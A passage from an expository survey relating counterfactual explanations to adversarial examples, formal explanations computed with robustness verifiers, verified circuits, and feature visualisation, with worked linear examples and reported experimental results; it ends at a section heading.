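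DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, has no weight to choose. It seeks the smallest change δ, in straight-line distance, that reverses the sign of the score. It takes the step

δ = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

and repeats it from each new point until the label changes. Each step is the shortest route to where the boundary would be if the model were linear.

*Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) fits PGD into the same scheme by treating its size limit as a distance that becomes infinite beyond ε. The paper describes all these methods as heuristics for one general problem, and concludes that explanations and attacks cannot be distinguished by their algorithms.

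### The linear case worked out

For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive each method's solution exactly, using squared straight-line distance and ignoring the limits on each variable. With m = s − f(x) for the change in score still needed, the solutions are

- Wachter: δ = m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)
- Carlini-Wagner: δ = c · w, for a score that has to rise
- DeepFool: δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

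All three methods move the input along the weights w and differ only in how far they move it. With s = 0, Wachter's solution approaches DeepFool's as λ goes to 0. The Carlini-Wagner solution matches DeepFool's at c = |m|/‖w‖². Any larger c gives the same point, because the loss is zero at the boundary and moving further would only add distance.

The three-variable example used earlier for gradients has w = (3, −1, 0.5), a score of 3 and ‖w‖² = 10.25. Every method has to lower the score, so each moves against w.

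| Method | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter, λ = 10 | −0.44 | +0.15 | −0.07 | 1.48 |
| Wachter, λ = 1 | −0.80 | +0.27 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
| Wachter, λ = 0.1 | −0.87 | +0.29 | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| DeepFool | −0.88 | +0.29 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, c of 0.293 or more | −0.88 | +0.29 | −0.15 | 0 |

For any λ above zero, Wachter's solution stops short of the boundary. An applicant who followed this advice exactly would still be refused, so either λ must shrink during the search or the target must be set slightly past the boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that λ increases until the score reaches its target, which can't be right when λ multiplies the distance, but would be right for the general form in Freiesleben (2020), *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, where λ multiplies the output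 term.

In the preprint of their paper, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) made a larger error. They dropped a factor of 1/λ when inverting a matrix, so they gave the best λ as ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1) and remarked that it could be negative. In the example, their formula gives λ ≈ 1.11, and putting that value into the correct solution leaves the score at 0.29 instead of 0. The published version restores the factor and replaces the formula with the limit λ → 0, so the claimed equivalence still holds, but only in that limit.

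The choice of distance affects the answer far more than the choice among these three methods. Wachter and co-authors recommended adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that variable typically varies in the data, because this favours changing few variables. If all three variables in the example vary equally, the smallest change by this measure is to lower only variable 1, by 1. If variable 3 varied ten times as much as the others, lowering only variable 3, by 6, would be a smaller change. An explainer and an attacker who used the same distance would get the same point from this model.

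### What the theorems bound

Real models aren't linear, and the searches don't run to their exact solutions. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore prove upper bounds on how far apart the results can be, for models that are linear near the input. For Wachter's method and DeepFool the bound is

‖x_W − x_DF‖ ≤ ‖ (m/λ)·(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) + (f(x)/‖w‖²)·I ‖ · ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix and the size of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. The bound for the Carlini-Wagner attack has −c·I in place of the last matrix. Pawelczyk and colleagues take from these bounds that the methods agree more closely for inputs near the decision boundary, where m is small.

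The bounds are very loose. In the example with λ = 1, Wachter's point and DeepFool's lie 0.08 apart and the bound is 8.7. With λ = 0.1, they lie 0.009 apart and the bound is about 95. The bound loosens as the solutions converge because it allows for movement at right angles to w, which neither method makes. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no violations on real data, but bounds this loose are hard to violate. The case for equivalence therefore rests on the exact solutions.

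The counterfactual method C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial example attack both search through a generative model, one trained to produce realistic data. An encoder turns the input x into a short code z, and a decoder G turns codes back into inputs. C-CHVAE looks for the smallest change δ to the code such that the classifier labels G(z + δ) differently from x. The attack looks for the code z̃ nearest to z such that the classifier labels G(z̃) differently from x. Substituting z̃ = z + δ turns one objective into the other.

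The proof of this equivalence assumes that there are no protected variables, such as age, which C-CHVAE can hold fixed. It also assumes that the two methods share an encoder and decoder, whereas the original methods used different kinds of generative model. Under these assumptions the objectives are identical, but the methods may still return different inputs because each samples codes at random within a growing radius until one changes the label. If the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor L, those inputs are at most L(r_C + r_N) apart, where r_C and r_N are the radii at which the two searches succeeded.

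### Income, bail and credit

To test the methods, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of three standard datasets, then used every method to turn unfavourable predictions into favourable ones. Adult has data on 48,842 people, and the models predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS has data on 10,000 criminal defendants, and the models predict whether to release them on bail. German Credit has 1,000 credit applications.

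For each person, they ranked the input variables by how a method had changed them, then correlated the ranking from a counterfactual method with the ranking from an attack. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings. In the averages below, NAE stands for natural adversarial examples.

| Data and model | Wachter and Carlini-Wagner | Wachter and DeepFool | Wachter and NAE | C-CHVAE and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and NAE |
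|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

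In every row, Wachter's method agrees more closely with the two gradient attacks than with the attack that searches a generative model, while C-CHVAE agrees more closely with the generative-model attack. The type of search a method uses predicts its result better than whether the method came from interpretability or adversarial attack research.

However, the set-up made agreement more likely. For a fair comparison, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave all the methods the same distance and let the counterfactual methods change any variable, without the restrictions that designers of explanations usually add. They also gave C-CHVAE and the natural attack the same generative model. The result is therefore about the core searches, not the advice a bank would send out.

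The logistic regressions don't reach 1.00 for Wachter's method and the gradient attacks, even though the exact solutions for a linear score are all parallel. This is probably because Pawelczyk and colleagues ran Wachter's method with the optimiser Adam, which rescales the step for each variable separately and so bends the path away from w.

### "Same problem, therefore same thing"

Wachter and co-authors themselves called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Spelled out, the argument for that view runs:

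1. A counterfactual explanation of a decision on x is a solution to the problem of finding the nearest input that the model treats differently.
2. An adversarial example for x is a solution to the same problem.
3. Things that solve the same problem are the same thing.
4. So counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing.

Few people accept the conclusion as it stands, because telling an applicant to earn more seems helpful, while telling them to alter 3,000 pixels doesn't. Wachter and co-authors gave two reasons for the difference. The first is that attack researchers use unsuitable distance measures, which spread tiny changes over many variables. The second is that the altered images don't come from any "possible world". The term comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed counterfactual statements by asking what holds in the possible worlds most similar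 to ours.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. They answer the point about distance with an attack that changes one clearly visible pixel and, for most images, can still push the network into at least one wrong class. This change is sparse but explains nothing. On possible worlds, they note that attackers have printed altered images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the network, which shows that such images can exist in the physical world.

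*Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) still treats possible worlds as the critical difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, but it interprets the idea statistically. A counterfactual should be a realistic example from the data distribution, with changes that a person can see and interpret. This standard is easier to check than Lewis's notion of a possible world, but by adopting it the paper concedes Browne and Swift's point, since an unlikely image is still possible.

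Browne and Swift accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are mathematically identical, but argue that they need not explain equally well, because that depends on what the changed variables mean. Income and grades mean something to the person receiving the explanation, but the redness of one pixel does not. On this view, a better search method would not make pixel-level counterfactuals explanatory. Researchers would have to find meaningful units inside the network and state the counterfactual in those terms. For example, a photograph labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. Browne and Swift doubt that this is generally possible yet, because few neurons seem to have a clear meaning.

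Freiesleben disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that any solution to the optimization problem is an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier is right about every input that has a right answer. The search still finds counterfactuals for it, such as a 9 that looks much like a given 3, but it finds no adversarial examples because the classifier never misclassifies an input. The two concepts therefore differ in that an adversarial example must be misclassified, which the objective does not require.

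He defines a counterfactual to x as an input x′ that minimizes d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f now stands for the model's label. He defines an adversarial example as any x′ within a distance ε of x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) is not the true label.

The definitions also differ on how close the changed input must be to the original. An adversarial example only has to be near, whereas a counterfactual explanation has to be the nearest, because a more distant one can include unnecessary changes that mislead. Freiesleben gives the example of a rejected applicant who is shown a changed application that differs in her gender as well as in whatever actually mattered. Her gender then looks like a cause of the refusal. He considers closeness the lesser difference, and describes adversarial examples as misclassified counterfactuals that may lie somewhat further away. Under his strict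 definitions, however, the two classes overlap, and counterfactuals include all adversarial examples only if "nearest" is relaxed to "near".

The argument from the perfect classifier is sound, but it doesn't explain why imperfect classifiers nearly always mislabel the solutions for photographs, even though the objective doesn't mention the true label. Freiesleben's explanation is that training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that images of different classes lie far apart in it. The nearest input with another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model's labels for such inputs are unreliable. Tables have fewer variables with simpler relations between them, so the same search more often finds a sensible input. He doesn't expect a better distance measure to fix the problem for images, because an adversarial image does look almost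 identical to the original. He suspects that the model hasn't learned the concepts people use.

### Three test cases

A network can label a photograph of a dog "ostrich" after a change that nobody can see. Freiesleben counts the changed photograph as adversarial because the true label is still "dog", while Browne and Swift count it as unexplanatory because the changed variables are pixels. They agree on this case, and most of the literature on attacks deals with similar cases, so it can't be used to decide between the two accounts.

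Browne and Swift's account easily accommodates the advice about income given to a refused loan applicant. It fits less well with another of Freiesleben's examples, in which an applicant gets the loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does. The number of pets is as meaningful a variable as income, and learning that it affected the decision is informative. Browne and Swift make the same point about hiring decisions based on race or age, where the counterfactual explains the decision even if it also discredits it. But the false claim about pets is clearly an attack. A change to a meaningful variable can therefore explain a decision and still be adversarial.

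Loans raise a different difficulty for Freiesleben's account, because it is hard to say what the true label is. Browne and Swift observe that when a bank follows its model, no fact outside the decision makes that decision correct. Nothing would then count as misclassified. Leemann and colleagues supply a true label by considering a scenario in which a panel of experts has the final say over the model, partly because European law restricts fully automated decisions. The panel may then turn down an applicant who did everything the model's counterfactual recommended. Leemann and colleagues call for "non-adversarial" recourse (advice on how to get a better outcome), which changes the panel's decision as well as the model's.

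In their experiments, the choice of model and distance often mattered more for this than whether the search method came from the recourse or the attack literature. Accurate and robust models gave less adversarial recourse. This would be expected under Freiesleben's definition, in which being adversarial depends on the model's errors and not on the procedure that found them.

Darkening a few pixels to close the top of a handwritten 4 can produce a borderline digit and change the model's label from 4 to 9. If readers would now agree that it is a 9, the model is right and the input is only a counterfactual. If they would still read a 4, it is also adversarial. If they disagree, Freiesleben's definition says that the digit has no true label and so can't be adversarial, even if somebody made it to misdirect a letter. This result is awkward because these are the inputs where a postal service would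 most want an answer. The digit is also awkward for Browne and Swift, because each pixel means nothing by itself, but anyone can see that the gap has closed. Freiesleben reproduces a similar pair in which a line at the lower left separates a 6 from a 5.

Meaning can therefore lie in the pattern of a change as well as in the individual variables, which weakens the claim that pixel-level counterfactuals cannot serve as explanations. With the claim amended this way, the two accounts are compatible. Freiesleben's condition identifies errors, Browne and Swift's identifies changes that a person can learn from, and the pets example meets both conditions.

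### Making attacks readable

If an image counterfactual needs a readable pattern, an explainer can run an ordinary attack and try to make its result readable. It can do this either by changing the classifier or by filtering the attack.

In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) credit Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) with finding that counterfactuals tend to be more meaningful when the classifier is more resistant to adversarial examples. Their explanation is that a flexible model can learn to respond to meaningless patterns, and that adversarial training removes those responses, so the search for a counterfactual can no longer end at such a pattern. A 2021 study found that producing interpretable counterfactuals was almost trivial for groups of adversarially trained networks.

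Most classifiers in use haven't had such training, though, and a counterfactual for a robust substitute doesn't explain the original. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) avoids retraining by building the attack through a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The diffusion model suppresses both fine-grained noise and changes that would take the image away from the training data, so the changes that remain are visible. The method works regardless of how robust the classifier is.

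*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) added causal guidance to the adversarial search. It starts from the same problem, that attacks on undefended models often produce imperceptible noise instead of meaningful changes.

Unlike retraining, filtering an attack leaves out part of what the classifier is sensitive to, as a cleaned-up gradient map does. Altmeyer and colleagues warn more generally that a method can produce plausible counterfactuals for a model that remains highly vulnerable to implausible ones. For example, a viewer who sees a convincing smile appear on a face may conclude that the classifier relies on smiles, when a smaller change, such as faint noise, would have changed the label.

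Their remedy is to hold the model responsible for plausibility, not the explanation method. During training, they run a gradient search for counterfactuals from a sample of the training examples and sort the results by how far the search has got:

- A finished counterfactual, which the model assigns to the target class with enough confidence, goes into a term that penalises the model for any mismatch between such counterfactuals and real examples of that class.
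- An unfinished one serves as an adversarial example, and the model incurs a loss for getting it wrong.

The same search therefore produces both explanations and attacks. Freiesleben's distinction relies on the true label, which is unknown for inputs generated during training, so the sorting uses progress towards the target class as a practical substitute.

Altmeyer and colleagues report that the implausibility of the counterfactuals fell by up to 90%. When some variables could not be changed, such as a loan applicant's age, the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual shrank by 19% on average. Robustness to attack improved throughout. The gain in robustness is the least surprising result, because training on unfinished counterfactuals is a form of adversarial training. The gain in plausibility and the smaller changes needed are better evidence that the explanations improved.

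Other methods borrow adversarial training but reverse its aim. Altmeyer and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani that deliberately makes a model susceptible to targeted adversarial examples for the favourable class, so that people it turns down are very likely to have some way to change the outcome. Whether this susceptibility is a vulnerability, as a security engineer would call it, again depends on the true label, meaning whether the people who use it really come to deserve the favourable decision.

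Freiesleben thinks it is safer to borrow explanation methods for attacks than attack methods for explanations. A search that finds the nearest counterfactual also works for an attacker, who needs only a nearby input. But a single gradient step, which is often good enough for an attack, doesn't guarantee the nearest input. In the three-variable example, the sign attack moves the input a straight-line distance of 1.15 to reach the boundary, while DeepFool moves it 0.94. Substitute models are even riskier for explanation, because a counterfactual computed on a substitute may describe a decision the real model never made.

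## Proving explanations with robustness verifiers

An attack can prove that a model's label can change, but not that it can't, because a better search might succeed where the attack failed. A robustness verifier is a program that takes an input and a limit on how much that input may be changed, and either finds a change within the limit that alters the label or proves that none exists. Researchers built verifiers to certify that networks resist attack, and some now use them to compute explanations that come with a proof.

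### Why this label, and why not another

These explanations are sets of input variables. Let f(x) be the label that a model gives to an input x.

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set A such that f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that matches x on A. It answers the question "why this label?"
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set B such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x′ that matches x everywhere outside B. It answers the question "why not another label?"

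A set is minimal if removing any variable would stop it from being an explanation. A minimal set need not be the smallest one, and an input can have many explanations of each kind. Unlike a Wachter-style counterfactual, a contrastive explanation lists the variables to change but not their new values.

Suppose a model takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the truth value of "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)". At (1, 1, 1) it outputs 1. Keeping x₁ and x₂ at 1 guarantees that output, and so does keeping x₁ and x₃ at 1, so the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Setting x₁ to 0, or both x₂ and x₃ to 0, changes the output, so the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}.

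Each abductive explanation here shares a variable with each contrastive one, which is an instance of a general duality. A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) sketches the proof. Fixing the variables in A guarantees the label exactly when changing the other variables can't alter it. This means that no contrastive explanation lies entirely outside A, so A hits, or shares a variable with, every contrastive explanation. The minimal sets that guarantee the label are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. For the reverse direction, changing the variables in B can alter the label exactly when no abductive explanation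 lies entirely outside B, and the rest of the argument is the same.

The idea goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. In 2020, Ignatiev, Narodytska, Asher and Marques-Silva proved the version for explanations of a single prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a corollary that a variable appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. For example, if an applicant's gender appears in no abductive explanation of a loan refusal, then no minimal change that reverses the refusal involves gender.

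### The link to attacks

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) relates contrastive explanations to adversarial examples under the L0 measure, which counts changed variables. If changing only the variables in a set B can alter the label, then some adversarial example differs from x in at most |B| variables. Conversely, the variables that an adversarial example changes always include a contrastive explanation. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is therefore the minimum number of variables that an adversarial example must change. In the three-variable model at (1, 1, 1), that number is one.

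Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack looks for the same minimum, but it is a heuristic, so it gives only an upper bound.

Verification papers call any input within the limit that gets a different label an adversarial example, even if the new label is correct. Under Freiesleben's definition, all of these inputs are counterfactuals, but only the mislabelled ones are adversarial examples. The rest of this section uses the verification papers' looser definition.

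*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) introduced the first duality between explanations and adversarial examples. The duality is global rather than tied to a particular input. A global explanation is a minimal set of variable values that guarantees a label for every input with those values, and a counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different label. Every explanation must conflict with every counterexample on at least one variable, since otherwise a single input could contain both and would need two labels.

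In the three-variable model, the global explanations for output 1 are "x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1" and "x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1". The counterexamples are "x₁ = 0" and "x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0". At the input (0, 1, 1), the model outputs 0, and the only local explanation is {1}. The values "x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0" would also guarantee a 0, but this input doesn't have them, so they can't explain its label.

### Explanations within a distance

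Neither duality limits how far an input may move, whereas verifiers work within a limit ε. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest that this mismatch is why explanation methods had not benefited from progress in verification. They added the condition ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε to both definitions, so an abductive explanation has to guarantee the label only within distance ε of x, and a contrastive explanation has to allow the label to change within that distance. The duality still holds, by the same proof. VeriX, a method that Wu, Wu and Barrett posted in late 2022, computes the same kind of abductive explanation.

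The choice of distance can change the answer completely. Huang and Marques-Silva use a model that outputs 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), the definitions give these results, where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes and L∞ is the largest single change:

| Limit | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| L1, ε = 0.45 | none | the empty set |
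| L∞, ε = 0.45 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| L1, ε = 1.5 | {1} | {1} |
| L∞, ε = 1.5 | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| No limit | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1, 2, 3} |

At ε = 1.5, x₂ and x₃ matter under L∞ because both can rise by the full 1.5, while under L1 their combined rise is limited to 1.5. There is no reason in the model to prefer either measure. In an attack, ε represents a change too small for a person to notice, but a loan applicant who asks why the bank refused has no such limit in mind. A distance-restricted explanation is therefore incomplete unless it states both the measure and ε.

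An explanation is empty when no change within the limit alters the label, so no part of the input has to stay fixed. This is the best possible result for a robustness certificate, but it doesn't show what the model relies on.

Izza and Marques-Silva argue that verifiers are better used to compute explanations than to certify robustness. Any classifier with real-valued inputs and at least two labels has a decision boundary, and inputs on the boundary can change label however small ε is. Certificates for a sample of test inputs therefore can't show that a model is robust everywhere, but each certificate is still valid for its own input and ε. Distance-restricted explanations also apply to only one input and one ε, so replacing certificates with explanations doesn't extend the guarantee to other inputs.

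### Freeing one variable at a time

Huang and Marques-Silva compute an abductive explanation by putting a series of questions to a verifier:

1. Fix every variable at its value in x.
2. Free one variable, and ask whether an adversarial example now exists within ε.
3. If one exists, fix the variable again. If not, leave it free.
4. Do the same for each remaining variable. The variables that are still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation.

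For the model "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" at the input (1, 1, 1), with no distance limit, freeing x₁ allows the output to change, so x₁ stays fixed. Freeing x₂ is safe because x₃ is still fixed at 1. Freeing x₃ as well would allow both to become 0, so x₃ stays fixed and the explanation is {1, 3}. Testing x₃ before x₂ would have given {1, 2}.

One pass through the variables is enough because freeing more of them never removes an adversarial example, so a variable that had to stay fixed early on still has to at the end. The reverse procedure produces a contrastive explanation. It starts with every variable free and tries fixing them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if an adversarial example remains.

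The verifier must let the user fix chosen variables, report only genuine adversarial examples, and find one whenever one exists. An attack such as PGD can meet the first two requirements but not the third. If PGD missed an adversarial example, the algorithm would free a variable that matters, and the explanation would no longer guarantee the label. When a verifier runs out of time, the algorithm can safely assume that an adversarial example exists and keep the variable fixed. The explanation still guarantees the label but may include unnecessary variables.

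Huang and Marques-Silva tested the algorithm on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has five input variables and 300 ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Earlier formal methods could only explain networks with about 20 ReLUs. Each explanation needed only five queries, but with the verifier Marabou it took from under two seconds to nearly five hours. At ε = 0.1, at least one query timed out in about a fifth of the runs. At ε = 0.05, the queries were usually faster, but nearly half the explanations were empty.

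### Faster searches and longer explanations

Images have far more input variables, so testing them one by one takes far more queries. Binary search can find a contrastive explanation with k of the m variables in roughly k·log m queries, which helps when k is much smaller than m. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) speeds up the search by running 30 verifier processes in parallel. Its algorithm, SwiftCXp, tests blocks of pixels at once to find ones it can discard. Once most of the remaining pixels seem necessary, it tests many of them separately in parallel and can confirm a whole batch in one round.

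The algorithm also narrows its search by ruling out any pixel that the verifier's first adversarial example left unchanged. This removed up to 60% of the pixels for handwritten digits but hardly helped for traffic signs, where the first adversarial example changed 99% of the pixels.

With a limit of four hours per image, sequential binary search never finished on three of the five networks tested, and it timed out on 20% and 35% of the images for the other two. SwiftCXp finished every time, averaging 18 to 933 seconds depending on the network. On the two networks where both methods produced explanations, their average times were close. SwiftCXp averaged 588 seconds against 611 for sequential search on one network, and 91 against 75 on the other, but SwiftCXp's averages include images on which sequential search timed out.

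The explanations were long, averaging between 66 and 572 pixels, while a standard digit image has only 784. A person can't learn much from a list of 572 pixels, even if it is provably minimal. The explanations were long partly because the distance limit lets each pixel change only slightly, so many pixels have to change to alter the label.

Abductive explanations can be long for the opposite reason. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) includes a three-variable case in which changing any one variable can alter the prediction. The only abductive explanation must contain all three, since it needs a variable from each of the sets {1}, {2} and {3}. If an adversarial example must change at least k of a model's m variables, no abductive explanation has more than m − k + 1 variables, because fixing that many leaves too few free to alter the label. This limit is weak for an image classifier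 that an attacker can fool by changing a few pixels.

Weakening the guarantee can shorten explanations. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) work with probabilistic abductive explanations, which need to preserve the label only with high probability. Computing these exactly is usually unrealistic, so their algorithms approximate them.

Another option is to look for the smallest explanation instead of any minimal one. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, a 2023 paper, notes that computing contrastive explanations and then finding their smallest hitting set is often faster than searching for the smallest abductive explanation directly. Finding that hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers can often find it in practice.

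### Circuits with guarantees

The same approach works for the components of a network. Researchers commonly test a circuit by replacing the activations of all other components with constants, such as zeros or averages (known as patching), and checking on sample inputs that the output stays close to the full model's. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample check with a verifier. They joined the full network and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then used the verifier to check whether any input within ε of the samples could make the two outputs differ by more than a tolerance δ. Their algorithm removes one component at a time and puts it back if the guarantee fails.

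They compared this with the same algorithm using only sample inputs. The components were single neurons for the digits and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Data | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
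| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the verified circuits held, which was guaranteed because the algorithm accepts a removal only if it passes the verifier's check. The more informative results are how often the sampled circuits failed and how few extra components the verified ones needed. Sampling took less than a second on average, and verification made the search thousands of times slower, even on networks that are small by current standards.

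Hadad and colleagues also tested whether circuits depend on the constants used for patching. They required the circuit to match the model for any activations the removed components could take on inputs in the region. Circuits found by patching with zeros passed 38% to 58% of the time, depending on the dataset, and those found by patching with averages passed 33% to 63%.

Minimality is harder to guarantee for circuits than for input variables, because adding a component can break a circuit. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, the output is the exclusive or of several components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One component carries x₂, the correct answer, and two others each carry x₁. The first component is a faithful circuit by itself. Adding one copy of x₁ breaks it, and adding the second copy repairs it because the copies cancel. An algorithm that removes one component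 at a time can stop with all three, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit.

They prove that this can't happen if the verifier checks both guarantees together, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of reachable activations is also reachable. The last condition is hard to meet, since the activations in one layer of a network normally constrain those in the next.

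When adding components can't break a circuit, the hitting-set duality also applies to circuits. The counterpart of a contrastive explanation is a blocking set, a group of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest faithful circuit is the smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components and used them to calculate a lower bound on circuit size. Some circuits from the one-at-a-time algorithm matched this bound, so no smaller circuit could have met the same guarantees.

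Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, but Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied them one layer at a time. They examined sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct their own input, and transcoders, which reproduce the output of one of the model's processing steps from that step's input. The verifier calculated an upper bound on how far each network's output could be from the activations it was meant to reproduce when synonyms replaced words in a sentence. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this bound tended to be larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds alone don't explain the trend.

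Including the verifier's bounds in training reduced the certified gap by about 90% for the autoencoder at GPT-2's sixth layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active internal features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. The autoencoder may not be the only cause, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed the underlying model's next-word prediction 21% of the time.

These guarantees do not cover every possible rewording. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from the activations produced by a sample of rewordings, rather than calculating every activation that could reach the layer. The proof would extend to the whole model only if each layer's verified region contained every output of the layer before it. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the region was about five times too small.

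## Inputs optimised to activate part of a model

Activation maximisation constructs an input that strongly activates a chosen part of the model, whereas saliency maps, counterfactuals and verified explanations begin with a particular input. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts the search from random noise, while Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image. Attackers run much the same search to find a single pattern that fools a model on many images.

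### One objective for pictures and attacks

Let a be the number to be raised, such as a neuron's activation or the score of a class. Feature visualisation and several kinds of attack are then all attempts to find the δ that maximises

E[ a(T(A(x, δ))) ] − R(δ)

A(x, δ) is the input built from δ and an ordinary image x, T is a random transformation such as a slight shift or rotation, and R is a penalty. E takes the average over images and transformations. The methods differ in what they choose for each part:

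| Result | Target a | Input A(x, δ) | Averaged over | Limit on δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Any neuron, direction or class score | δ | Transformations | R keeps the image readable |
| Targeted adversarial example | Score of the attacker's class | x + δ | Nothing, as x is one fixed image | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| Universal perturbation | Score of the attacker's class | x + δ | Many images | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
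| Adversarial patch | Score of the attacker's class | x ⊙ (1 − m) + δ ⊙ m | Many images, positions and transformations | The area of the mask m |

The formula for the patch comes from Liu and colleagues. The mask m is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Unlike a universal perturbation, which can cover the whole image but has to be faint, a patch covers only a small part and can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes. Liu and colleagues also describe an untargeted universal perturbation, which only has to change the label of most inputs. There, a is the loss on each image's correct class.

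In the three-variable linear model from earlier, with the score 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, the best input depends on how its size is limited. With no limit, the score has no maximum. With the penalty λ‖x‖² that Simonyan and colleagues used, the best input is w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights (3, −1, 0.5). With an L∞ limit of ε, the best perturbation is ε·(1, −1, 1). It adds 4.5ε to the score of every input, so it is universal without any averaging. In a deep network the gradient changes from one image to the next, so an attacker has to optimise over many images to find a perturbation that works on most of them.

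### Why the result looks like noise

Maximising a neuron's activation with no penalty usually produces fine, high-contrast speckle that depicts nothing recognisable but activates the neuron more strongly than any photograph does. This unconstrained feature visualisation is in effect an adversarial example with no limit on the size of the change. As with adversarial examples, small changes to many pixels add up, and the objective does not favour similar values in neighbouring pixels, which photographs mostly have.

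Interpreters have three main ways to get a readable picture:

- They can penalise fine detail. The usual penalty is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels that reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the penalty discourages speckle but allows edges.
- They can describe the image in other terms than pixels. If the search adjusts the strengths of waves of different widths, it can still reach any image, but each step changes broad patterns as readily as fine ones. If it adjusts the inputs of an image generator, it can reach only images that the generator is able to produce.
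- They can require the activation to survive random shifts, rotations and rescaling. A pattern that works only when every pixel is exactly in place then scores badly.

Attackers who make physical patches use some of the same techniques for a different reason. A printed patch will appear at an unknown angle, size and distance, so it has to keep working under transformations, and printing and photographing it would remove very fine detail.

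Each of these techniques adds something to the picture that did not come from the model. Researchers also tend to keep a technique if it makes the pictures easier to understand, so legibility alone is poor evidence that a picture is faithful to the model. Adversarially trained networks need less help from these techniques to produce legible pictures.

### Attacks made to be understood

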